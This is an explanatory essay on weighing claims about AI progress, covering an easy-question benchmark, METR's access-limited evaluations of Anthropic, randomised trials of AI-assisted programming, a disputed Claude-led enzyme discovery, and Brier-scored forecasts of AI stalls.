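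*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, and all scored 100 per cent when they got credit for succeeding at least once. A booster and a critic could therefore quote 100 and 86 per cent from the same experiment, both accurately.

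Each original question in the exam had to make at least one of five existing models fail at least once in four attempts, and the failure had to look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many easy questions that models always get right, so the 86 per cent does not measure how AI does on easy questions in general. Google, whose researchers wrote the exam, kept about 80 per cent of the questions private. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a rival's model came first, with 92.4 per cent.

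Fixing the questions beforehand doesn't always produce a clear score. In June, the best model got "six or seven" of the ten research problems in First Proof's second round (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can test a model before its release only if the company gives them access. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of the summary, so readers can take them into account.

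METR later spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

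METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the assessment, though they need not rely on Anthropic's alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

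### Felt speed and measured speed

Honest users can be wrong about whether AI helps them, so randomised trials are useful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take. A computer then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't pick easier ones to do with AI.

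The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. On average, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and afterwards the programmers thought it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40 per cent.

The trial is weak evidence about other people and later tools. The programmers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues also warned that future models might speed up the same people on the same work. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

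| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten original programmers, follow-up | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, follow-up | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later ranges include zero, and METR considers the follow-up unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so the true saving was probably larger.

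METR published its trial data, which let an outsider test whether the speed-up varied by task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If programmers kept similar tasks out of the trial, it understated the benefit of AI.

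METR's November 2026 pilot avoided these refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning only the model. This design can show that one model is more useful than another, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

Surveys are easier to run, but they again rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Boosters who quote the threefold figure are relying on the kind of impression that was wrong in that trial. The 19 per cent slowdown that some critics still quote was measured with tools that programmers have since replaced.

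### The enzymes that Claude found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

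The announcement and the reaction to it involve four separate questions.

| Question | Evidence that would help settle it | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system exist? | Other biologists find the same genes, and laboratory tests show that the enzymes work together | Mestre's objection supports it |
| Is it new? | Dated records of earlier work | Disputed |
| What does it do? | Laboratory experiments | Unknown |
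| How much of the work did Claude do? | A full record of the instructions and of people's choices | Disputed |

The claim is only that the system resembles CRISPR, and a system can resemble CRISPR without being useful for editing genes. Until someone knows what this system does, calling it a new medical tool would be an overpromise.

Anthropic and Mestre both have credit to gain or lose, so neither is a disinterested judge. But Mestre's objection is good evidence that the system exists, because it implies that a second group had found essentially the same thing. It also counts against the claim of novelty. A literature search could not have tested that claim, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. If the Copenhagen team had posted a hash of its draft, as Anthropic does for software flaws, it could now prove what it knew, and when, without having published the result.

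A database search has no fixed standard for success, so the number of attempts matters a lot. If all the agents ran the whole time, together they searched for almost 20,000 hours. Readers need to know how many other candidates the agents flagged, how many of those were false, and who picked this one. Someone could check the comparison and the cost by running an ordinary search program on the same databases and seeing whether it finds the system for less money.

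It is harder to settle how much of the work was Claude's. Rather than accuse anyone of deliberate copying, Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is true, it rules out two ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the search, but it doesn't show how much guidance the staff gave. An outside biologist could judge that from the complete logs. Evidence that a person had pointed the agents towards this family of enzymes would undermine the claim that Claude led the discovery.

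### Testing a stall forecast

A stall forecast should pass the same test. It needs a date, a measure, a threshold and a public score. In December 2026, a critic could write, "There is a 70 per cent chance that no model will score above 60 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0 by the end of 2027." The best score is now about 49, so the critic would be predicting a gain of at most about 11 points in a year. Anyone could score the forecast in January 2028.

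The choice of measure can make a critic right for the wrong reason. Someone who had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would stay below 85 per cent might have been right because of the benchmark's faulty tests. A careful forecaster would name a second measure and say beforehand how to judge the forecast if the testers withdraw the first. This matters in practice because Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

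*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic compared recent progress with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A critic could also use that earlier pace as a yardstick and predict that progress will fall to less than half of it. But METR's estimate that the pace had doubled had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and a measurement this rough would miss a mild slowdown.

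For the public score, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The critic's 70 per cent would score 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters who exaggerate can expect a worse score than if they state the probability they actually believe.

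Boosters and critics can be graded on the same scale, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A booster might give a 90 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and a critic might give a 90 per cent chance of a stall by then. If AI keeps improving but falls short of AGI, both would be wrong and score 0.81.
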